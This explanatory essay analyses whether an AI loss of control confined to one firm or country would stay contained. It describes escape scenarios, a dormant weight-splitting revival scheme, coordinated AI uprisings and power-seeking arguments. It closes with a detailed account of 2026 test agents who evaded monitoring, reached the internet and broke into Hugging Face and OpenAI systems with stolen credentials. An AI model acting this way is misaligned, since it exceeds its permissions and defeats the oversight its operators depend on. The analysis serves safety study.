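# Whether a Localized AI Loss of Control Would Stay Contained or Spread

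## What a localized loss of control is, and what it would mean for it to last

A localized loss of control is a hypothetical situation in which an AI system escapes human control inside one firm, sector or country while everyone else keeps control of their own AI systems. It is unclear whether that situation could last. People might shut the system down within days, it might spread until no institution could stop it, or the rest of the world might live alongside it for years, as it does with computer viruses and hostile states. Which outcome looks likely depends a good deal on what "control", "local" and "last" mean, and researchers use "control" in several incompatible ways.

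### What there is to lose control of

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that record how strongly each unit acts on the next. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run a copy of the model. Running a copy takes far less hardware than training did.

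Inference means running a trained model. A chatbot uses inference to write every sentence, and an AI that had escaped its operator's control would need it for every action, so model weights can do nothing without chips to run on. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act over many steps. An agent is a model with enough scaffolding to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. It can write files, browse the web, run programs and hand tasks to other agents.

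These parts can be in different places. A company's servers in one country may hold the weights while the agent sends commands to machines in another, and a spare copy may be on a disk elsewhere. So "local" could refer to where the weights are, where inference happens or where the effects occur. A localized loss of control is local in a fourth, institutional sense, meaning that control has failed in one firm, sector or country while the institutions outside it still control their own systems.

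### When control counts as lost

Bengio and colleagues count control as lost when at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and getting it back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The second condition replaces "no clear path to regaining control", the wording in the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps. The old wording left it unclear whether a disaster that people could undo at ruinous expense would count, but the new wording includes it. If an AI held a country's power grid for a month until engineers rebuilt the control systems, that would be a loss of control, even though it ended in recovery.

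*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes the new definition and builds a scheme on its distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Extremely costly cases need a response plan, in which responders first contain the system by attacking what it runs on (data centres, networks, power, factories, robots), then neutralize the threat, then rebuild. No response plan helps in impossible cases, so the only useful work is done beforehand. Examples include physical shut-off switches for energy infrastructure that only humans can operate, and hardware that refuses commands without cryptographic authorization. With enough of these measures in place, a scenario that would have been impossible to recover from becomes an extremely costly one. The same AI could therefore cause either kind of case, depending partly on how well the world has prepared.

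Other definitions depend on whether the operator has control. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sets the threshold at the point where a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) likewise refers to objectives that an AI's operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. The two approaches give different answers when a thief steals a model and runs it, because the operator has lost control of that copy but it is not outside *anyone's* control. They also give different answers when a company cannot stop its own system but the state can. "Anyone" is the better test for whether a loss of control stays local, because it takes account of outsiders who might step in.

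Some cases fall below this threshold. An escape occurs when an AI system acts beyond the limits its operator set, whether or not its weights have left the operator's machines. The incidents of 2026 were escapes. A rogue AI is one that acts under no human's direction and resists attempts to stop it. An escaped system need not be rogue, since it may be pursuing its assigned task by forbidden means.

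People can also lose control of an AI that doesn't resist them. Bengio and colleagues call it passive loss of control when people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. They set such cases aside to focus on AI systems that actively undermine oversight. The Singapore document covers both kinds. Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes adversarial from accidental loss of control, and counts runaway interactions among many AI agents as accidental. Most of the argument about containment concerns the active kind, in which an AI is trying to escape.

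### What "bounded" means in the Apollo taxonomy

The most detailed attempt to grade losses of control comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) went through 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to attach an economic cost. They placed those 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which covers both stopping the AI from doing more and halting whatever it has already set going. (Their image is a row of dominoes. Interrupting the harm means stopping the cascade, and standing the fallen ones back up is a separate job.)

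The result is three grades:

- **Deviation** is harm that people can contain easily. An AI coding tool that wiped a company's production database, against explicit instructions, belongs here.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in this band. In one of them an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal.
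- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios are here, and all four end in human extinction.

The border between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion of damage, a 2011 US threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. On the graph, a cost of D dollars scores 100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so $550 trillion scores 100 and the $1.4 billion border scores 62. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs around $30 billion, which scores about 71.

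A loss of control is "bounded" here if people can eventually contain it, even if it spreads widely first. Stix and colleagues mention in a footnote an AI that sets off mutual bombing whose effects would be "at least geographically constrained", but the definition doesn't depend on geography. If an AI disrupted servers on every continent for a month before engineers removed it, the event would be bounded but not localized. Stix and colleagues also point out that a Strict loss of control could start from events in a single country, so an event that is localized at first could still turn out to be Strict.

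Another weakness of the taxonomy, for our purposes, is that every scenario sits on the diagonal of its graph. Stix and colleagues found it hard to put a dollar figure on persistence, so they used the same figure as for severity. They think the two are roughly equivalent for the cases they plotted, which may be true. But a lasting localized loss of control, such as a rogue AI that did modest damage every year and that nobody could get rid of, would most naturally be low on severity and high on persistence, and the graph has no scenarios there. Gruetzemacher's scheme leaves room for such a case only in a footnote acknowledging that irreversible scenarios will vary in severity and need not end in extinction or catastrophe.

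### What it would mean to last

A state can last a long time without being stable. A state is stable if some force restores it after a disturbance, as gravity returns a marble to the bottom of a bowl. A transient state changes into another without any new outside cause, like a marble rolling down a slope, though this may take years if the slope is shallow enough. A third kind of state lasts only until something disturbs it, like a marble on a level table, because no force restores it.

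To put the same idea in symbols, let x be the share of the world's AI computing power that a rogue AI commands, and let f(x) be the rate at which that share changes. The share stays constant where f(x) = 0. Such a point x\* is stable if f is positive just below it and negative just above it, so that the share returns to x\* after a small loss or gain. If f is not zero at the current share, the situation is transient. Computing power is a crude measure, since an AI might do a great deal with very little of it, but on this measure a stable localized loss of control would require a stable point strictly between 0 and 1.

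A localized loss of control can last only if two forces are present. One has to stop the rogue AI from growing: a shortage of chips it can reach, good computer security, or a controlled rival AI, meaning one of comparable ability that still serves its operators and that they can use against the rogue. The other has to stop people from eliminating the rogue AI, such as an ability to make new copies faster than defenders delete old ones, or human protectors. An argument that establishes only the first force implies that people will eliminate the AI, and one that establishes only the second implies that it will spread.

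Gruetzemacher's account of containment shows how easily a one-sided arrangement can look like a lasting one. A rogue AI may survive containment, provided it can no longer operate freely. If responders then restore the networks without neutralizing it, they are back roughly where they began. They could leave the restrictions in place indefinitely, which Gruetzemacher calls a sure but extremely costly way to neutralize the threat. But the AI would probably keep quiet, and the temptation to reconnect everything would be strong. The standoff lasts only while people maintain the restrictions, so its stability depends on whether the political will to maintain them recovers after it weakens.

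### Survival, spread and dominance

Arguments about escaped AI often conflate three claims. The first is that the AI would survive, meaning that a runnable copy would continue to exist despite efforts to remove it. The second is that it would spread to more machines, organizations and countries. The third is that it would prevail over the humans and controlled AI systems opposing it. None of these follows from the others. For example, a copy of the weights on a forgotten disk survives without spreading, and an AI running on a single cluster could in principle prevail if it could persuade or threaten the right people.

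Gruetzemacher sorts adversarial incidents by how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure, and the four resulting types pull the claims apart nicely. A "nuisance rogue" scores low on both: it resists shutdown but poses no serious containment problem. A swarm of self-replicating agents of modest ability has spread across cloud servers and home devices, and is hard to eradicate because there is so much of it, yet it has no obvious route to power. A highly capable system that has only just broken free is in the opposite position. It might prevail later, but for a short while it still depends on machines that people can identify and switch off. Only the type that is both capable and embedded threatens to survive, spread and win together. (Gruetzemacher reserves the name "rogue AI" for that last type, which is narrower than the usual meaning.)

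A localized loss of control can end up in one of three ways. Eradication leaves no runnable copy of the AI outside human control. In an endemic state, the AI persists at a limited level, and institutions can beat back its outbreaks but never get rid of it. In a general loss of control, no remaining institution can reverse what has happened. Nobody can remove the AI in either of the last two cases, but in an endemic state someone can still undo its gains.

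### Three hard cases

Suppose an AI system at a large developer starts running its own projects on the company's machines and hides them from the monitoring software, but never sends its weights anywhere. It has escaped, because it is acting beyond its operator's limits, but the company may still control it. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it, and the company has that ability as long as someone can cut the power to one building. Gruetzemacher would put this case in the mildest of three classes of response, where measures reach no further than a single data centre. It becomes a localized loss of control if switching the system off would do ruinous damage, for example because hospitals and banks depend on the same machines, or if the AI has won over the people who can switch it off.

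The case is harder to classify when a company has not noticed the problem, because it has a working off switch but no reason to use it. It seems most sensible to treat control as lapsed but easy to regain, so the case still counts as an escape. This situation is unstable, since the company could discover the problem and regain control, or a copy of the weights could be sent outside, after which control would no longer be easy to regain. Gruetzemacher expects that, after that point, an incident too big for one data centre will probably involve far more than two or three. No data support this guess, and it counts data centres rather than firms or countries, either of which may own dozens.

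A dormant copy that nobody knows about is not operating, so on the standard definition it is a stored hazard, like a virus sample in a freezer, rather than a loss of control. Gruetzemacher describes a more dangerous version. Before its defeat, a rogue AI splits its weights across many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When news reports suggest that governments are relaxing their emergency measures, the program reassembles the model and starts it with a prompt the AI wrote in advance. The scheme would need stolen credentials for many devices, and Gruetzemacher concedes that it might run intolerably slowly. But while the trigger program is running, part of the system is still operating, so the AI has survived in a way that weights on an idle disk have not. It would still not register on Apollo's persistence axis until the model restarted, because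 before then there is no harm to interrupt. A world with such a copy also looks exactly like one where the AI has been eradicated, so any announcement of eradication is a statement about how thoroughly people have searched.

The country whose government takes orders from its AI is a harder case still, because humans keep all the formal powers. Ministers sign the decrees and could, on paper, switch the system off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and holds that it is always relative to who has it and at what level. A president who sets the goals and uses the AI to reach them is in control, even if the citizens have lost it. If the AI chooses the goals and the president carries them out, the president has lost control at the level that counts, even while keeping it over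 smaller matters. The paper adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, so a government has also lost control if its AI systems have made its affairs too tangled for it to govern.

A workable test is whether the government could dismiss the AI and keep it dismissed without unacceptable harm. If it could, the AI is a very influential adviser. If it couldn't, the country has suffered a localized loss of control, quite possibly a passive one, and quite possibly without any AI escaping.

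This is also the case that seems most likely to last. The AI would have an army, a police force and a recognized border, and outsiders who tried to remove it would risk a war. Gruetzemacher notes that an incident may begin in a single state, but that dealing with entrenched systems will require either coordination between governments or violations of other nations' sovereignty. If the AI tried to expand beyond the border, the neighbours' armed forces and AI systems would resist. Both of the forces that a stable outcome needs would be present, but it is unclear how strong either would be against a much more capable AI.

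## The argument that an AI able to escape one organization could soon escape everywhere

For a localized loss of control to last, something has to stop the rogue AI from growing. Plenty of people who worry about AI doubt that anything would. If an AI can get out of one organization, they reason, the same skills will get it into the next one, so a loss of control that begins in a single firm is only a transient stage on the way to a general one. People often make this argument in a sentence or two, which hides how much it assumes. Written out, it has five premises:

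1. An AI that escapes a well-defended organization has a general ability to defeat defences.
2. Other organizations have no better defences.
3. Software copies cheaply and fast.
4. Almost any goal gives the AI a reason to expand.
5. The AI gains ability faster than others can respond.

If all five are true, an AI that escapes one organization will soon be beyond control everywhere.

### Three versions of the argument

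The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes the steps. Researchers build an AI that helps improve itself and eventually does most of that work. It then forms a long-term plan, pretends to be harmless, escapes if it has to, and acts in the open. Along the way it may acquire "superpowers" such as hacking, social manipulation and technology research.

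Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. By that definition, an AI with the hacking superpower can beat other organizations' defences, so the first two premises follow automatically. The argument then depends on whether an AI would reach that level before anyone else came close. Bostrom's conclusion includes this condition. In a passage quoted by a 2020 blog summary of *Superintelligence*, he says it holds "at least in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures that humans arranged beforehand.

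Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everyone if people built it with anything like current techniques under anything like present conditions. A mostly sympathetic reviewer spells out the title this way in *Book Review*, adding only a "probably". The book illustrates the claim with a story about Sable, an AI that gradually escapes from a single company and then causes human extinction. The book's online notes, *Resources for Chapter 6*, call it "a dicey affair" to counter, contain or keep up with such systems.

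In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do only what a capable person could do remotely from a computer, so his argument doesn't rely on superintelligence. In one of his scenarios, humans have been cautious and are running few such systems, which leaves a lot of unused computing power for an escaped one. (Carl Shulman calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".) A single AI hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits some human allies and starts earning money. The allies rent more servers until they are running a huge number of copies, and the operation might look like a trading firm to outsiders. This is the closest of the three to the five premises, because it starts with one escape and doesn't assume that the AI is already stronger than everyone else.

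### What one escape reveals

To break out of a well-run company, an AI would have to find security flaws, chain them together and avoid the monitoring. Little of that skill is specific to one company's machines, so people take an escape as a sign of general ability.

But the first escape will probably come from the organization with the weakest safeguards. Suppose ten companies run similar AI systems. The chance of an escape each month is 0.1% at nine of them and 10% at a careless tenth. The first escape will come from the careless company about 92% of the time, and it would be weak evidence about whether the AI could escape from the other nine.

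An escape is stronger evidence that an AI could break out of almost anywhere if a less able system would have found that escape much harder. Suppose observers initially see a 10% chance that an AI has this ability. If it escapes from a poorly secured test, which an AI with the ability would do 90% of the time and a more limited one 45% of the time, they should raise their estimate to 18%. If it instead escapes from a well-secured facility, where those figures are 50% and 1%, they should raise it to 85%.

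The OpenAI escape of July 2026 is somewhere in between. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press report, the models escaped what was meant to be a "highly isolated" testing environment, but OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards for the test. They then used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models therefore beat a second organization's defences, but one break-in at a startup is weak evidence about whether an AI could breach the defences of armies or rival labs.

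Breaking out of a developer's network also differs from breaking into other networks. An AI starts inside its developer's network, often with working credentials and a legitimate reason to run code there, but it is an outsider everywhere else.

A defender of the argument can reply that an escaped AI chooses its targets, and that it can run copies of itself on badly managed servers. Karnofsky accordingly worries about any AI that can find *enough* security holes, which is a much lower standard than beating every defence. This reply seems right about spread, but it doesn't show that a general loss of control would follow, because the best-defended institutions may also be the ones most able to reverse what has happened.

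### Independent and shared defences

The premise that other organizations are no safer has decent support. Karnofsky suspects that exploitable flaws are common and that finding plenty of them takes competence rather than genius. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster formerly at OpenAI, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI labs assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated them already and could take anything it really wanted. If the leading labs couldn't keep out a determined state, most firms presumably couldn't keep out an AI of similar skill.

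However, knowing that defences are weak on average doesn't tell us whether they would fail together. Suppose an AI attacks 100 organizations and has a 2% chance of success against each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the AI gets in somewhere with probability 87%. Now suppose that all 100 organizations rely on the same defence, and the 2% is the chance that the AI can beat it at all. The attempts largely stand or fall together:

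| | 100 independent defences | One shared defence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 87% | 2% |
| Average number of successes | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of five or more successes | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 fall | practically zero | 2% |

The average is the same in both columns, but the risks are very different. If the targets have independent defences, the AI will probably get into at least one and almost certainly won't get into all of them. If they share a defence, it will probably get into none, but if it does succeed, it will get into all of them. The 87% therefore doesn't show that the AI would escape everywhere. That conclusion requires either a common weakness or an AI so capable that its chance against each separate target is close to 100%.

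Organizations use many of the same operating systems, cloud companies and software libraries, but have their own passwords, staff and procedures, so their weaknesses are partly shared and partly separate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a common flaw lets an AI into all 100 organizations, and that otherwise it has an independent 1% chance of getting into each. It would then get into at least one about 64% of the time and into all 100 about 1% of the time.

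The simple calculation also assumes that the AI can make 100 attempts without being shut down. Suppose instead that each failure carries a 5% chance that someone notices and shuts the AI down for good. Its chance of succeeding before that happens is then at most 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 29%, however many targets there are. If many copies attack at once, catching one may not stop the rest, which would raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

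Defenders can also learn from a breach. When they discover a flaw in shared software, one patch can fix it for every user, so an attacker has to exploit the flaw widely before the patch spreads. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press in the ABC News report that the abilities language models use to attack computer systems also help people analyse threats and build defences. This is some reason to think defences would improve, at least in organizations that use such models to find their own flaws before attackers do.

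### Copying the file and running the copies

The premise about copying seems the most likely of the five to be true. Karnofsky estimates how many copies could run, using assumptions from a forecast in which human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training the system takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (roughly 300 million years), or some 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

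Those copies belong to the developer, though. An escaped AI that obtained a ten-thousandth of that computing power could run about 30,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of a large company. That would still be a serious problem, but the premise fully holds only for the file, because running copies requires hardware that somebody else owns.

Karnofsky answers that an AI could rent servers through human allies or by posing as a customer, since nobody has to turn up in person. The Spectator reports that Yudkowsky and Soares likewise accept that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. There are now experiments on the separate question of whether an AI could install working copies of itself on machines it had broken into.

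### Whether almost any goal is a reason to expand

An AI able to spread would also need a reason to. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, thinking better, improving their technology and acquiring resources. *The Problem*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute MIRI, applies the thesis to obstacles. If an AI is trying to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is, and so is being shut down.

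An AI might, however, break its limits only to finish a task. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would only delay it. The OpenAI models appear to have behaved more like this than like an AI trying to take over. According to ABC News, they apparently targeted Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task. An AI of that kind has no further use for other people's servers once it has what it needs.

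Bostrom replies in a footnote that limited goals can still lead to unlimited expansion. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use spare resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the AI keeps checking as long as using the resources has no downside and it has no better use for them.

The condition about cost matters here because a newly escaped AI would have to steal or pay for every chip, and each theft might reveal it. Bostrom notes that agents without cheap access to resources may not find it worthwhile to acquire more, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. The paperclip reply works for an AI that has already taken over, but it is much weaker for one that has only just escaped, whose best plan might be to make its target number of paperclips and stop.

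Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the thesis conflates three claims of very different strength: that power is useful to an agent, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back for a similar reason.

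Part of Thorstad's evidence is that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused on moral grounds when asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence because, as MIRI points out, an AI can answer an ethics test the way its developers want without having the values. The distinction itself still holds up, and the July escape fits it, because the models broke into another company to carry out a task, which is far from seeking control over everyone.

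Gallow tests the thesis by drawing an AI's desires at random from all possible desires and asking what it would be rational for the AI to do. Gallow finds that the AI would be biased towards keeping its desires unchanged, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Gallow allows, however, that in some decisions keeping choices open may also mean gaining power. Escape looks like one of those decisions, since a spare copy beyond the developer's reach preserves a lot of choices.

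The argument can still work with a weaker premise, though. If only 2% of escaped AI systems would try to expand, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 100 independent escapes would lead to an attempt, by the same arithmetic as before. A comment in the online discussion of *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* makes the related point that getting the first very capable AI right isn't enough, because each later one must also be safe or existing AI systems must stop it. This weaker version doesn't imply that an AI will spread after any single escape, only that one eventually will if escapes keep happening.

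### Whether the AI would outrun the response

MIRI gives several reasons to expect AI to improve rapidly. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of Go to beating any human in three days. And an AI that can redesign itself may get better at doing so. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress would force decisions far faster than human institutions were designed to make them.

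Containment depends on the AI's speed relative to everyone else's, including people with AI systems of their own. A rogue AI that commands 1% of the world's AI computing power would have to grow 99-fold relative to the other 99% to match it, or about 6.6 doublings. If its computing power doubles every month while everyone else's doubles every six months, it catches up in eight months. If its power doubles every five months instead, catching up takes more than 16 years. At equal rates it never catches up. The argument that the AI could "soon" escape everywhere therefore requires it to have a large and lasting growth advantage.

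It is not obvious how an escaped AI would gain a decisive lead over other systems. The developer still has the same model and far more chips, so any feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research should run faster there. Millidge (2026) expects such loops to be too slow for any one system to pull far ahead of its rivals before they develop comparable abilities, citing diminishing returns to intelligence, physical limits on hardware and the narrow gaps between competitors. Rivals can also form coalitions against whichever system is ahead.

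Extra intelligence may also bring less power than expected. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who observes that most of the growth in brain size that led to humans did not greatly increase power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to us with a human's relation to a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

The Sable story deals with this difficulty by giving the AI an early lead. A critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the story's "parallel scaling technique" a plot device to produce a sudden jump in ability. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a retelling of the story, disputes that the danger depends on such devices. It says that the retelling's Sable is closer to a scaled-up language model running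 as many separate copies, and that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why competitors, who would also have more capable versions, would fall behind.

The disagreement is mainly about what the AI must act faster than. The premise about speed is very plausible if the AI's opponents are human institutions working at their usual pace. If they include controlled rival AI systems, the premise holds only if those systems are weaker, slower to act, or unable to copy the rogue AI's methods, which would contradict the strategy-stealing assumption.

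### When nothing has to travel

Control could also fail everywhere without any AI breaking into anything. Many organizations may already run copies of the same model, installed by their own staff, and if its weights contain a dangerous flaw, every copy has it.

In an extreme version that Kokotajlo described to Rodriguez, one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top models, and around ten "minds" could end up deciding almost everything. A hundred government departments with a hundred AI assistants might look like a hundred separate safeguards when they all depend on one training run.

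The earlier arithmetic for a shared defence also applies to a shared model. If each of 100 organizations used an independently trained model with a 2% chance of a dangerous flaw, an average of two would have the flaw, and the other 98 could help to deal with it. If all 100 used the same model, there would be a 98% chance that none had the flaw and a 2% chance that all of them did. Buying models from different companies might help less than it appears to, because developers who train on similar data with similar methods may produce similar flaws.

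A flaw shared by every copy of an AI may not show itself everywhere at once. Copies work under different instructions, with different tools and permissions, and a copy that schedules hospital appointments may never meet the conditions that make another misbehave. A simultaneous failure requires either a common trigger, such as a faulty update or a widely reported event, or coordination. Karnofsky describes coordination in which AI systems across the economy mostly behave well while waiting for a chance to act together, much as a population may avoid doomed local uprisings until a revolution looks winnable. He says little about how they would coordinate, beyond suggesting channels such as email. A single copy that informed on the others could also spoil the plan.

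The similarity between copies of a model also helps defenders. Once investigators find a flaw in one copy, they know to look for it in the others, and the developer can withdraw the model everywhere. This works only if investigators find the flaw before it does serious damage and organizations can function without the model.

This variant undermines the idea of a localized loss of control in a different way, because when the first firm lost control, the others would only have seemed to control their own systems. Humans also could not rely on those systems to counter the rogue AI, since they would share its flaw. Karnofsky considers the suggestion that many companies and governments with AI would balance one another, and replies that what matters is how the total resources of AI systems compare with those of humans. But that holds only if the AI systems take the same side. If they have different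 flaws, or some have no flaw that matters, a balance of power is still a reasonable hope.

### What the argument would prove

If all five premises hold in their strong forms, a localized loss of control would soon spread, because the AI can get into other organizations, has a reason to do so, and becomes more capable before anyone can stop it. This conclusion would apply only to an AI with broad abilities and a motive to expand, not to every system that gets out of a test environment.

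The argument depends most on the premise about speed. If that premise is true, the failure of another would mainly delay the outcome, because an AI that keeps gaining on everyone else can return to defences it failed to break and can eventually afford the hardware it lacked. Even motive matters less if escapes are common and one expansionist AI among them would be enough. But if the premise about speed is false, the result might be an endemic state even if the other four are true, with the AI breaking into new places while defenders recover old ones. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions they leave unsettled. An escape from one company can't settle it either, because an AI may be capable enough to get out and still be losing ground to the people and systems it escaped from.

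## What the escapes of 2026 showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They then spent several more days working their way into OpenAI's own research systems before anyone there realized what was happening. OpenAI published a long technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside view the same day, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

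The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to do much of the reading, so their figures are estimates. They examined events only up to 13 July, and most of what is known about the following weeks comes from OpenAI.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI intended its agents to work without contact with one another and, in many cases, without internet access. But they shared a repository from which they could install software. On 8 May, during training, an agent whose task was impossible without the internet tried to get out through the repository and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some were using a flaw in the repository to reach the internet.

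An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July still didn't know about the message board or what it meant.

On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the repository. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents carried on until 4 July, when their traffic crashed the service. This time OpenAI took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used to become administrators and rebuilt the system. The rebuild also erased the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

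The agents that rebuilt the board ran on a model that had been in training while the old board was in use. OpenAI later found in a review that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to collaborate and for probing their surroundings. The company had cleaned its machines, but the habit was probably in the model's weights by then. The pattern came back because OpenAI decided to run the same model on the same kind of task, so it is only a little like a stable state that returns after a disturbance.

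### From a test to another company's servers

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

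OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a plea for help. More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 had sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. The next day agents combined them with previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, read private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

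About 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began took part. OpenAI had launched all of these agents, so none were new copies that the attackers had installed. The project spread beyond one group because the agents were mostly the same model, were stuck on similar tasks and could read each other's notes. This is the closest real case so far to a failure that spreads without any AI moving to another system, although it did need a channel between the agents. Some agents looked at the board, judged the activity unethical and did not take part.

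### What ended it

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know the cause, but think some outside process probably killed the runs. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so the stop was presumably luck.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with its own AI tools and cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Three days later, it publicly reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had attacked it and that it didn't know which model was behind the agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

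Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert that day about unusual use of credentials finally led to a proper investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered the connection with Hugging Face and began stopping the tests and blocking the agents' routes to the internet. It disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

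OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were on the internet again, or 54 days counting from their first successful internet access in May. It noticed nothing until about eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, which is more than 12 times as long as they took to spread across Hugging Face's clusters.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had such monitors in July but wasn't running them on these tests. The estimate is plausible, but it applies to the monitoring as it stood in August, after the company had studied the incident. The episode of 27 June also shows that an alert doesn't help much if the person who receives it thinks the activity is part of the test.

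### What left OpenAI and what stayed behind

In OpenAI's account of the intrusion, the agents took credentials, private datasets and source code. The account mentions model weights only as something the company locked away afterwards, so it seems that none left. The agents didn't need to take them, because the model ran on OpenAI's hardware and acted through sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that carry out whatever commands a model issues. OpenAI could therefore end the activity by stopping its own runs, even though the effects had reached Hugging Face.

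Hugging Face suffered by far the most serious break-in, though it found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing company, and used it as a base. Modal says its own platform was not breached. In its July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two.

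Later agents used some of what earlier ones had built. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model in a separate test found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. This did not require the earlier agents to be running or anyone to plan it. Wijk and colleagues also mention a later set of agents that rediscovered the message board after 13 July and picked up some of the first group's methods.

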